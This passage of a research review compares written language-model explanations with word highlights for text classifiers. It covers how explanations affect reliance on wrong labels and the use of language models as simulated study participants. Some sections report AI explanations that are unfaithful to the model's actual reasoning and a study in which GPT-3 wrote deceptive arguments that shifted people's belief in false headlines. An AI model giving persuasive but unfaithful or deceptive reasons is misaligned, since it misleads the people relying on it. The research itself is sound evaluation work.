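- The grammar and punctuation were awkward.
- The reviewer claimed to be a "huge fan" of the brand without saying why.

It ended by acknowledging that the mentions of children might suggest a real customer, but said that the other signs outweighed them.

The other explanation was a copy of the review with coloured words. Deeper colours marked words that had contributed more to the network's output, but nothing explained why those words mattered. The copy also had no capitals or punctuation, and some words were split between lines, so it was harder to read for reasons unrelated to the highlights.

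### What readers preferred

The 166 participants were online shoppers recruited through a crowdsourcing site. For each of six reviews, they saw both explanations side by side and spent at least two minutes on the review. They answered every question on a five-point scale from −2 (highlights "much better") to +2 (written explanation "much better"), with 0 meaning no difference.

| Quality | What participants compared | Average preference | Effect size |
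|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Which explanation satisfied them and met their expectations | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | Which was easier, clearer and made the AI's decision more transparent | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | Which increased their trust in the decision | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | Which helped them decide and feel confident | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | Which convinced and influenced them more | 1.04 | 1.03 |
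| Cognitive load | Which took less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The effect size is the average preference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.8 is large. All six averages favoured the written explanations, and all were statistically significant.

The significance tests treated the 996 sets of ratings as independent, although each person supplied six. This makes the results look more precise than they are, but the preference is too strong for the error to matter. Even if each person had rated all six reviews identically, leaving only 166 independent sets, the smallest average would still be more than eight standard errors from zero. The preference is less certain to hold for other reviews, because everyone judged the same six.

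Participants apparently formed one general opinion of each explanation and applied it to nearly every question, so their ratings of the six qualities are not six separate findings. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, and trust and decision support had one of 0.96. Cognitive load was the exception, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35. It is therefore hard to tell whether a high score for understandability means that participants found the explanation understandable or just liked it.

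None of the measures tested accuracy. Even for "decision support", participants only reported whether an explanation had helped them make a better decision, and nobody checked their decisions. Participants did not have to predict the classifier's output, and ChatGPT had labelled all six reviews correctly, so they had no mistakes to catch.

An earlier study by Shajalal and colleagues gives some evidence about accuracy, though only for the highlights. Twelve master's students rated the authenticity of three reviews from one star to five, then rated them again after seeing LRP highlights. The students did not know that all three reviews were fake. Of the 36 ratings, five moved towards "fake", seven moved towards "genuine" and 24 stayed the same. The average barely changed, from 2.36 stars to 2.33.

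The highlights evidently gave these students little help, but nobody tested the written explanations in the same way. The popularity of the written explanations does not show that they help. In Lai, Liu and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, the tutorial that most people found useful did not lead to the highest accuracy.

### Complaints and requests for a mix

Many of the shoppers found the highlights confusing or arbitrary because nothing showed how the marked words related to the label. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant", which is a request for a word–label explanation. Others wanted only the most important words highlighted.

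The students in the earlier study had made a similar objection. Several said that they judged a review by its structure, its tone or the text as a whole rather than by single words. Two of them rated how much sense the highlights made, giving scores of two or three out of ten.

Naveed and colleagues argue that highlights suit tasks such as sentiment classification, where certain words clearly indicate a label, but not fake-review detection, because fake reviews use much the same vocabulary as genuine ones. This argument may be too strong for the hotel reviews, where words such as "Chicago" did help to predict the labels, even though readers did not recognise them as evidence.

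A small minority of participants saw an advantage in highlights, mainly because they were quick to take in. Some also criticized the written explanations as long or repetitive. Several participants suggested combining a short written explanation with a few highlights, and the researchers support this. The explanation could give a reason, and the highlights could show which passage to check.

Word highlights and a written explanation can together explain a prediction only if both describe the same classifier. Combining these two would have attached ChatGPT's reasons to words that had influenced a different network.

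### Where the written reasons came from

The prompts for the written explanations contained no word scores, probabilities or other measurements of how ChatGPT had reached its label. Naveed and colleagues state that they did not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic.

ChatGPT's explanation may not give the actual reasons for its label, even though it produced the two together. The prompt told it to base the label on the cues, but that instruction is not evidence that the cues determined the label. One way to check would be to remove the mention of the son's birthday from the toy review and see whether ChatGPT still called the review fake. The researchers did not test whether the explanations were faithful, and they list this as a limitation.

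In the published explanations, awkward grammar was a sign that the toy review was fake, while spelling mistakes such as "there claws" and "grantedt" were signs of a real customer in two genuine reviews. Each reason sounds sensible alone, but together they would not help a reader predict how ChatGPT will label another review that contains a mistake.

Another explanation was partly wrong, although its label was correct. The review described the confused plot of an e-book and repeated several times that the characters were in a bar. ChatGPT reasonably mentioned the repetition, but it also objected that the reviewer had not discussed the screen or battery of the Kindle, Amazon's e-reader. A genuine review of a book would have had no reason to mention either. The second prompt did not include the review, so ChatGPT could not check the reasons against the review at that stage.

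The high ratings therefore show that participants found the explanations plausible, but not that they understood the classifier. Participants even favoured the written explanations when rating which one made the AI's decision more transparent. The second prompt also included an instruction to write convincing text, so the high persuasiveness ratings partly reflect ChatGPT's compliance with it. Convincing text can do harm when the label is wrong, but this study could not test that.

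Naveed and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that an explanation has to make sense of both the classifier's decision and the review. A faithful explanation that nobody can use fails at the second task, and they recommend testing both. Their ratings show that readers recognised the evidence the explanations cited, but not whether that evidence affected the classifier or distinguishes fake reviews from genuine ones.

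### Using readers' judgement as a filter

An explanation can also use readers' own reasoning while keeping the classifier's evidence. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used that reasoning to choose which of a sentiment classifier's LIME highlights to show. Participants first read ten film reviews and either wrote down the words they considered important or criticised the highlighted ones. A small model learned from these responses to predict which other words each person would consider relevant. The display then greyed out highlights predicted to be irrelevant, such as "this" and "to".

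In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 new reviews, half of which the classifier had mislabelled. Those who saw filtered highlights felt they understood the AI better than those who saw all the highlights did. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.09) or overreliance (p = 0.06). A second experiment filtered the highlights according to other people's choices. Across both experiments, the researchers report some evidence of better decisions and less overreliance.

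People gave higher ratings for understanding even though they saw less of the evidence the classifier had used. If a classifier counts "this" as negative, hiding the word makes the classifier look more sensible than it is. Still, every word that remained highlighted came from an explanation of the classifier's prediction, unlike the reasons ChatGPT gave for its labels.

### Putting the same highlights into words

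The preference for written explanations might come partly from reading sentences instead of interpreting colours. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly by presenting the same word scores in different forms. The scores came from integrated gradients and explained BERT's labels for film reviews and news articles. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics saw each text with one form of explanation, guessed BERT's label, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7.

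A heatmap showed the scores as colours. For the second form, a program inserted the highest-scoring words and phrases into template sentences such as "The words … are most important". These sentences contained only some of the information in the heatmap. For the third form, the language model GPT-3.5 received the text with a score after each word and wrote a free-form explanation of the prediction. The researchers removed label names from these explanations so that they would not give away the answer.

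| Form | Correct guesses, film / news | Helpfulness, film / news | Ease of understanding, film / news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% / 79.8% | 4.73 / 5.26 | 4.35 / 5.02 |
| Template sentences | 87.5% / 79.5% | 4.46 / 4.65 | 4.67 / 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% / 77.6% | 5.80 / 5.63 | 5.88 / 5.77 |

People found the templates, which put the scores into sentences, slightly easier to understand than the heatmaps for film reviews, but not for news. They rated the templates less helpful for both and did not guess BERT's labels any better with them. This suggests that putting the scores into sentences is not enough to produce a large preference.

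GPT-3.5 received much higher ratings, but it changed the content as well as the wording. In 90% of its explanations for news articles and 48% of those for film reviews, it added associations, for example that certain words express positive emotions. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants said they valued these associations, as well as summaries of the text. Some of the changes were mistakes, such as when "good premise" became "bad premise" in one explanation.

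On news articles, GPT-3.5's explanations had the highest ratings but the lowest accuracy. The accuracy gap was only about two percentage points and, with ten participants, may be due to chance. But a language model that guessed BERT's labels also did worst with GPT-3.5's text, which supports the suspicion that some information had been lost.

GPT-3.5's better result on film reviews may be partly due to label leakage. GPT-3.5 sometimes remarked that a prediction was hard to explain. According to the published percentages, it did so for 11 of the 20 film reviews that BERT had mislabelled and 13 of the 56 mislabelled news articles. Film reviews had only two possible labels, so a reader who saw such a remark could choose the less obvious one, whereas news articles had four, which still left three possibilities. This fits the results for mislabelled texts, where GPT-3.5's explanations led to more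 correct guesses than heatmaps on film reviews (85% compared with 74%) but fewer on news (65% compared with 70%).

### Separating wording from content

Feldhus and colleagues' results suggest that readers value added reasons more than the change from colours to sentences. The results do not prove this, because GPT-3.5's text was also more fluent and varied than the templates.

Adding text to an existing display does not separate the two causes either. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation displays, including a highlighted biography, with and without text from a language model. The text raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. It explained how to read the displays, but it also added information. One text, for example, included the finding that heatmaps had improved factory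 inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, a reason for trust that was not in the display.

An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of an explanation's format from the effect of its content. Two groups would learn which words influenced the classifier, and the other two would learn which credibility cues did. Within each pair, one group would see highlights and the other would read sentences. The numbers in brackets are invented average ratings on a five-point scale.

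| | Classifier's important words | Credibility cues |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | Deeper colours for more important words (2.5) | A different colour for each cue, such as orange for contradictions, with a key (3.1) |
| Sentences | The same words and their importance, stated in sentences (2.7) | The same passages and cues, stated in sentences (4.1) |

Naveed and colleagues compared only highlighted important words with cues written as sentences. Here, that comparison would show a difference of 1.6 points, but not how much of it comes from the content and how much from the format. In the full table, sentences add 0.2 points for important words and 1.0 for cues, an average of 0.6. Cues add 0.6 points as highlights and 1.4 as sentences, an average of 1.0. Together, the two averages make up the 1.6-point difference. The larger gain from sentences for cues could mean that people appreciate sentences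 mainly when they state a reason.

The comparison works only if the highlights and the written explanations convey the same information. If the sentences explain why a contradiction is suspicious, the colour key must explain it too. Language models tend to add such reasons unprompted, so researchers would have to check the text for them. *How good is my story?* (2024) offers a starting point, because it uses a second language model to separate statements that can be checked against SHAP scores from assumptions that go beyond them.

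All four groups would also need explanations of the same classifier. Researchers would first have to confirm that the cues affect its labels, for instance by correcting a contradiction and checking whether the probability of "fake" falls. Each participant should see only one kind of explanation and then predict the classifier's labels for new reviews without help. Those predictions would show whether people learn the most about the classifier from the explanations they rate most highly.

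## Written explanations when the classifier is wrong

The shoppers who preferred ChatGPT's explanations of fake reviews saw only correct labels. When a label is wrong, a written explanation could expose the bad reasoning behind it or give people a reason to accept the mistake. Experiments that report results for right and wrong predictions separately have mostly found that people make at least as many mistakes with written explanations as without them.

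### News stories and a simulated classifier

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge eight news stories with help from a simulated AI system, whose output the researchers had prepared themselves. The system rated each story from 0 to 100% true. The researchers deliberately made two of the eight ratings wrong, presenting one true story as fake and one fake story as true. They chose clear-cut stories for these two so that participants had a fair chance of noticing the errors.

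Each participant used one of three versions. The basic version showed the story, its source and date, and the AI's rating. The second added a readability grade. It also highlighted passages relevant to the story's truth in yellow and emotional language in cyan. The third added a short written explanation instead of the grade and highlights. People wrote these explanations and could include facts from outside the story, so the explanations resemble a fact-checker's verdict more than an account of how the classifier reached its rating.

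Participants judged each story before and after seeing the AI's output. Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the AI's 75%. Journalists scored 88% alone and 89% with the AI, which was not a significant change.

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level. The evidence is thin, because the accuracy tests they report compare crowdworkers with journalists within each of the three versions, not one version with another. With highlights, journalists did significantly better than crowdworkers (p = 0.02). The difference was not significant with written explanations (p = 0.32), but it was not significant in the basic version either (p = 0.06). Only seven to ten journalists used each version, so these tests could easily miss a real difference.

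Highlights and written explanations both increased crowdworkers' trust in the AI, and their trust did not differ significantly between the two.

To measure how far people followed the AI, the researchers calculated

(second rating − first rating) / (AI's rating − first rating),

and kept the result between 0 and 1. Someone who first rated a story 80% true, saw an AI rating of 20% and moved to 50% would score 0.5. Both groups moved less towards the wrong ratings than towards the right ones, and journalists moved least. Even so, both groups became less accurate on the two wrongly rated stories after seeing the AI's output.

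The paper warns that written explanations led crowdworkers to trust the AI blindly. But it combines the results for wrong ratings across all three versions, so they do not show whether the explanations did more harm than the rating alone.

### Written reasons compared with a label alone

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers read messages in which a tutor praised a student, and judged whether the praise was effective. Effective praise mentions something specific the student did, unlike "good job". The language model GPT-4 labelled each message, wrote a reason for its label, and highlighted the parts it considered good praise. GPT-4 chose the highlights itself, so they do not measure which words influenced its label.

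Every participant judged 20 messages with each display, and GPT-4's label was wrong for four of the 20. The table shows how often people answered wrongly, with tutors first and crowdworkers second.

| Shown with the message | Mistakes when the label was wrong | Mistakes when the label was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% |
| Label | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% |
| Label and highlights | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% |
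| Label and written reasons | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% |
| Label, highlights and written reasons | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% |

Written reasons significantly increased mistakes when the label was wrong and significantly reduced them when it was right. Highlights had neither effect. People apparently read the reasons, since they spent 10 to 12 seconds on each message when it came with reasons and 6 to 7 seconds when it came with the label alone.

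Overall accuracy did not change significantly, because fewer mistakes on the many correctly labelled messages made up for the extra ones on the rest.

GPT-4's first five labels were always correct by design, which may have encouraged people to rely on it. But this was true of every display with a label, so it cannot easily explain why written reasons made a difference.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on more than one kind of input, found a milder version of this pattern. Written explanations increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, but the difference was not significant. According to the paper, these results do not show that people used explanations to tell good advice from bad.

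### Arguments for a false answer

A written explanation can mislead people even when it doesn't describe a classifier. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on 589 people. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating, which gave 11,780 observations in total.

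Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason. To produce the reasons, the researchers had GPT-3, an older language model, read a headline and complete the sentence "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…", so it generated support for whichever label it was given. The reasons were arguments about the headline and could not explain a classifier's decision, because no classifier had made one.

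The table shows how wrong labels changed belief on the five-point scale, and how much the reasons added.

| Headline | Effect of a wrong label alone | Additional effect of a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| False, labelled true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True, labelled false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This may be because the ratings had more room to move, rather than because the deceptive explanations were better arguments. If someone correctly suspects that a headline is false and rates it 2, an honest explanation can lower the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can raise it by three. The comparison between deceptive explanations and wrong labels alone is more convincing, because both push ratings in the same direction.

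People accepted some arguments more readily than others. Danry and colleagues separated logically valid explanations, whose conclusion would follow if their premises were true, from invalid ones. Suppose the false headline is "City bans dogs from its parks." "This is true because the council banned dogs from all public land in May" is a valid argument with a false premise. "This is true because many residents dislike dogs" is invalid, because residents can dislike dogs without the city banning them.

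Readers rated their belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower when the supporting argument was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference, though invalid arguments were estimated to lower belief slightly more than valid ones. So people discounted bad logic only when an explanation defended a false claim. Discounting bad logic also doesn't protect readers from a valid argument built on an invented fact, which they can detect only if they know the truth or can look it up.

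### Well-written explanations that did not help

Explanations written from attribution scores at least start from a measurement of the model, unlike GPT-3's arguments. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether highly rated explanations of this kind improve decisions. Their model predicted a household's weekly electricity use from numerical data, not text. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned SHAP values into written explanations. Similar explanations had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study.

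The same two language models then carried out five tasks with and without the explanations, making 2,730 judgements. No human participants took part. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any task. In one task, they appeared to make the models less likely to detect that a prediction was unreliable because its input was unusual.

In another task, the judges estimated how far a prediction was from the true value by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time when they saw the SHAP values and the model's general performance, and 39.2% when they also saw a written explanation, a difference that was not significant. Always choosing the most common range would have scored 48%, so the judges did poorly whichever information they saw, and the task is weak evidence of what a capable reader could learn from the text. Lukassen and colleagues also report that text raised the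 judges' confidence whatever its content, but in this task adding the explanation to the other information did not raise confidence significantly.

The study gives a reason to doubt that well-written explanations are useful, but it does not show how people respond to wrong text classifications. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, did test people, but the task was answering questions about a passage, not classifying it. Their 136 participants judged answers from an AI that was right half the time. Those who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to score lower. Participants rated highlights from integrated gradients worst but scored highest with them, although scores did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation.

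Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, people inclined to distrust it had an advantage. The negative correlation might therefore disappear with a more accurate system.

### When readers can check the reasons

People who saw GPT-3's arguments about headlines had nothing to check them against. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave participants the evidence as well. The 208 crowdworkers each judged eight factual claims that a language model had classified as true or false, half of them incorrectly. For every claim, participants could open the two documents the prediction was based on, then chose whether to use the prediction or do more research.

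Every group saw the model's prediction and a certainty score. One group also saw written reasons for the prediction, another saw written reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a control group saw nothing more. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model labelled it false, and the written reason quoted a document in which the original author had said this only of badly placed windmills. A reader could open the document and find the sentence.

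| Written explanation | Correct predictions used | Wrong predictions used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the prediction | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The written explanations had no significant effect on how often people followed correct or wrong predictions. People in all three groups followed correct predictions about twice as often as wrong ones. Some participants did find the explanations useful for catching mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." People in the two explanation groups also reported using the explanations less often when the prediction was wrong.

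Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence helps people avoid overreliance. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every group had the documents. People could also choose to do more research, which may have made it easier to reject a prediction than if they had had to choose the opposite label.

Some people also relied on the written explanations instead of checking every document. In the control group, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. This did no measurable harm here, but it could if an explanation misquoted its source, because fewer readers would notice the error.

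### Expertise

Readers may not need documents if they already know enough to judge the reasons. The journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' study judged most stories correctly without help, and they followed the wrong ratings less than crowdworkers did. This fits the earlier biography experiment, in which people who could do the task alone were more likely to resist a wrong label.

In Chen and colleagues' study, training was not enough to make tutors good at spotting GPT-4's errors. Without AI, tutors were no better than crowdworkers at judging praise (70% and 71% correct). They accepted fewer of GPT-4's wrong labels overall than crowdworkers did, but they also rejected more of its right ones, which suggests general caution instead of skill at finding errors. Written reasons weakened that caution. With the label alone, tutors made significantly fewer mistakes than crowdworkers on messages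 GPT-4 had mislabelled. When written reasons were added, the gap shrank from about ten points to five and was no longer significant.

In the headline experiment, people who rated their own knowledge more highly were more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. They gave these ratings after seeing the feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed. To test whether expertise protects people, researchers should measure how well participants do the task alone, as Schmitt and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did.

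### Explanations that argue for both labels

An explanation of a wrong label usually presents only one side. Also showing the case for the other label might give readers a reason to doubt the wrong one. Readers in Qu, Guo and Wang's lab study similarly weighed explanations against their own rules of thumb. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that agreed with or contradicted each other.

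A language model wrote two explanations for each claim. One discussed the claim's wording, such as emotional language, and the other discussed the speaker's record and the setting. Sometimes both explanations supported the same answer, and sometimes one supported "true" and the other "false". Participants did not see an overall verdict from the AI. In the first experiment, 213 people judged claims about COVID-19. In the second, 231 people from a different crowdsourcing site judged claims about COVID-19 or politics and saw the two explanations one after the other. The table shows their accuracy, with ranges where the order of the explanations varied.

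| Explanations shown | First experiment | Second, COVID-19 | Second, politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 48% | 56% |
| Wording only | 73% | – | – |
| Speaker and setting only | 71% | – | – |
| Two that agreed | 85% | 69–74% | 70–78% |
| Two that disagreed | 61% | 32–35% | 22–29% |

In the first experiment, people who saw conflicting explanations did no better than those who saw none, although they rated the two explanations as more useful than participants who saw only one rated theirs. In the second, they did worse than they would have by guessing. One of the two explanations always pointed to the right answer, so people must have sided with the misleading one more often than not. In their comments, some described checking both arguments for gaps, while others described holding on to the part that matched what they already believed.

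These results are evidence against the idea that conflicting arguments automatically make people more careful. But the agreeing and conflicting explanations were for different claims, and claims that produce conflicting explanations may be harder to judge. The averages also do not separate out the cases where two agreeing explanations were both wrong, which is where overreliance would appear. Participants saw no verdict, so the experiments did not test whether a counterargument helps people overrule one.

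Bansal and colleagues came closer to such a test by showing highlights for both labels, but these did not improve accuracy. To find out whether written counterarguments do better, researchers could show everyone the same correctly and incorrectly labelled texts and vary only whether the explanation argues for the predicted label or for both labels. If counterarguments help people judge the reasons, the number of wrong labels people reject should increase more than the number of right labels they reject.

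## Language models in place of human subjects

Word-deletion scores are one way to avoid the cost of experiments with people. Some researchers now have language models make the participants' predictions instead. They call this automated simulatability, and they call the model that makes the predictions the simulator. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator for about seven dollars.

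### How the score works

The simulator predicts a classifier's outputs once without explanations and once with them. The score is

accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations.

A prediction counts as accurate if it matches the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong.

Suppose researchers choose 100 film reviews, 50 that the classifier labelled correctly and 50 that it labelled incorrectly. The table shows invented results for two simulators.

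| Simulator | Matches on the 50 correct labels | Matches on the 50 wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without explanations | 45 | 15 | 60% |
| A, with explanations | 46 | 24 | 70% |
| B, without explanations | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| B, with explanations | 50 | 0 | 50% |

With simulator A, the explanations score +10 points, almost entirely because they help A predict more of the classifier's mistakes. Simulator B labels the sentiment of every review correctly but uses no information about the classifier, so any explanation scores zero with B. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the explanation was useless or that the simulator never used it.

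### Quoted evidence and written reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compared attributions put into words with reasons a model writes about its own answer. It tested question answering rather than classification. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, received one question and the model's answer, with or without an explanation, and then predicted the same model's answer to another question about the same passage. The researchers used 1,204 such question pairs.

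They produced the attributions by altering parts of the passage and measuring which parts mattered most to the answer. A fixed template then quoted the most important sentence, the most important word or both. In another version, GPT-4o-mini turned the selected evidence into one fluent sentence. The three models also generated their own explanations, either after answering or as step-by-step reasoning beforehand. The table shows the change in the percentage of answers that the simulator predicted exactly.

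| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Fluent rewriting | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reasons given after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Among attributions, whole sentences helped most, though step-by-step reasoning helped more. Single words made almost no difference, and fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of quoting the sentence.

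These gains may reveal little about how the models reached their answers. The published prompts gave the simulator both questions but not the passage, so an explanation that quoted the passage could supply the answer to the second question. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini guessed 1890. With the model's reasoning, which mentioned that the passage described only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

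Two of the paper's checks support this suspicion. Quoting a random sentence from the passage improved predictions of Llama's answers by 4.5 points. Reasoning from a different model worked nearly as well as Llama's own, adding 22.8 points when it came from Qwen and 19.0 when it came from Mistral. The sentence that the attribution method rated most important helped far more than a random one, so the method was selecting something useful. But many unanswerable questions in SQuAD closely resemble answerable ones, and a sentence that mattered for the first question may often have been relevant to the second.

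The size of the gain also depended on the simulator. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, quoting the most important sentence improved predictions of Llama's answers by 3.9 points instead of 16.9. With those quotations, the two simulators gave exactly the same prediction only 29% of the time.

In another test, the researchers trained a smaller language model to imitate each model's answers, with or without explanations in the training data. The smaller model then answered new questions using the passage but no explanation. Training on the quoted sentences, which had helped a simulator that could read them during the test, made little difference to the smaller model's accuracy, changing it by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Training on step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

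### Solving the task instead of simulating the classifier

ConSim returns to text classifiers, using biographies, film reviews and tweets. It hides the explanations during the test, as Hase and Bansal did with people. The explanations describe concepts, which are patterns in a network's internal numbers. One way to present a concept is to list the words that activate it most strongly, such as "dentistry" and "teeth".

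Explanations made no significant difference when the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, was given the real label names, such as "surgeon". Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself instead of using the concepts, so they reran the test with labels such as "Class_0", whose meaning the simulator had to work out. With these labels, explanations produced a clear gain.

Across all settings, non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first, and sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Two older methods ranked below showing no explanation. A smaller set of experiments with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings.

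*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a September 2026 paper with the same first author, examined both the shortcut and the attempt to block it. The researchers used four newer simulators and six collections of texts. They tested concepts, word scores from methods such as LIME, and reasons written by a language model. They broadly reproduced ConSim's ranking, with sparse autoencoders now first and the same two older methods near the bottom.

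The clearest sign of a shortcut came from a set of film reviews on which the classifier was right half the time. Even without examples of the classifier's outputs, every simulator matched the true sentiment of more than 90% of the reviews. The simulators matched the classifier's output on only 45% to 53% of them, depending on the simulator and the information it received. They behaved almost exactly like simulator B in the invented example.

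On several other collections, simulators matched more than 70% of the outputs without seeing any examples or explanations. Someone who always gave the true label would score 50%, so these simulators must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. They could have done this without understanding the classifier, because an ambiguous text can mislead two programs in the same way.

Adding explanations changed the scores little. Concepts typically raised the average score by one to three points with three of the four simulators, but every kind of explanation lowered it with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. LIME came first among ten word-scoring methods, but its average lead over each of the others was less than half a point, and none of the differences between the ten was significant.

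Even an apparently poor explanation could score as well as a good one. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept supporting "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave only evidence against "dentist", with words such as "scholarship" and "professor". The simulator averaged 71.2% accuracy with both methods. Explicitly telling it to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally made its predictions worse.

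Anonymous labels prevent a simulator from classifying texts by label name, but an explanation can reveal the names. The researchers added a trivial explanation whose only concepts were the class names, so that it linked "Class_0" to "surgeon". The simulator could then solve the task itself again.

When the real class names were visible, this trivial explanation ranked in the lower middle and scored only 0.2 points above no explanation. With anonymous labels, it ranked first, 2.2 points ahead of sparse autoencoders and 13.8 ahead of no explanation. Hiding the class names in the explanations too would not fully solve the problem, because words like "dentistry" and "teeth" also reveal the class.

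The researchers recommend that every anonymised test include a trivial explanation of this kind, many of the classifier's mistakes, and tasks that the simulator cannot easily solve. In their experiments, the clearest benefits came with emotion labels that are hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance". They caution that small gains do not prove the simulators ignored the explanations, and that larger models might behave differently. Larger models might be better at imitating a classifier on request, but they would also be better at solving easy tasks without its help.

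### Do simulators agree with people?

Even a simulator that used the explanations properly might rank them differently than people would. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking. They cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) as evidence that language models can approximate human participants. In that paper, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues repeated one earlier experiment with seven language models instead of people.

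In that experiment, participants predicted whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or a chemical was safe. They had seen explanations that either stated the cause of a prediction or described what would have changed it. The language models reproduced most of the original conclusions, though the results varied between models and depended on whether a model had access to its earlier answers. The inputs were short lists of facts, such as a driver's weight and the amount drunk, so the study is only indirect evidence about text classifiers.

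Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) provide a broader test in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They argue that a simulator does not have to match people's scores as long as it ranks the explanations in the same order. It will do so if its errors differ by less than the gap between people's scores. For example, people in one teaching experiment averaged 63.6% with one kind of explanation and 59.0% with none. A simulator that scored 20 points too high in both conditions would keep the right order. If it scored 20 points too high with the explanation and 26 too high without it, its scores would be 83.6% and 85.0%, which reverses the order.

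Kenny and colleagues adapted five human experiments for 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.65 with people's, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the opposite. Three of the five experiments compared only three conditions, which makes high correlations more likely by chance. Without ties, the correlation for three items can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and half of all random orderings give a positive value. The researchers also treated the human rankings as exact, although chance affects them too.

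Only one of their comparisons involved text classification, using the biography task on which Chen, Liao and colleagues had tested highlights and similar biographies. The language models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their accuracy, so Kenny and colleagues based their main result on the income task from the same study. They warn that other text classification tests may have the same problem. Even a perfect match with the human ranking would have been weak evidence, because that ranking came from 13 people.

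The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) makes a more confident claim, referring to an established positive correlation between simulatability and people's evaluations of how useful explanations are. The claim comes from a chapter that reproduces an earlier paper, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024).

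The correlation may exist, but the paper does not demonstrate it. The paper gives no figure for the correlation and cites no study directly for it. Just before making the claim, it cites *Evaluating Explanations* for the idea that a trained program can stand in for a person. Its own simulatability test used trained neural networks rather than people to predict other networks' outputs.

More direct evidence comes from giving similar tests to people and to programs trained to make the predictions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of user studies, reports that large differences between explanations in the human results also appeared in the simulated ones. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), the original paper, warns that small differences may not carry over to people, and that a program's accuracy does not measure how useful an explanation is to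 them.

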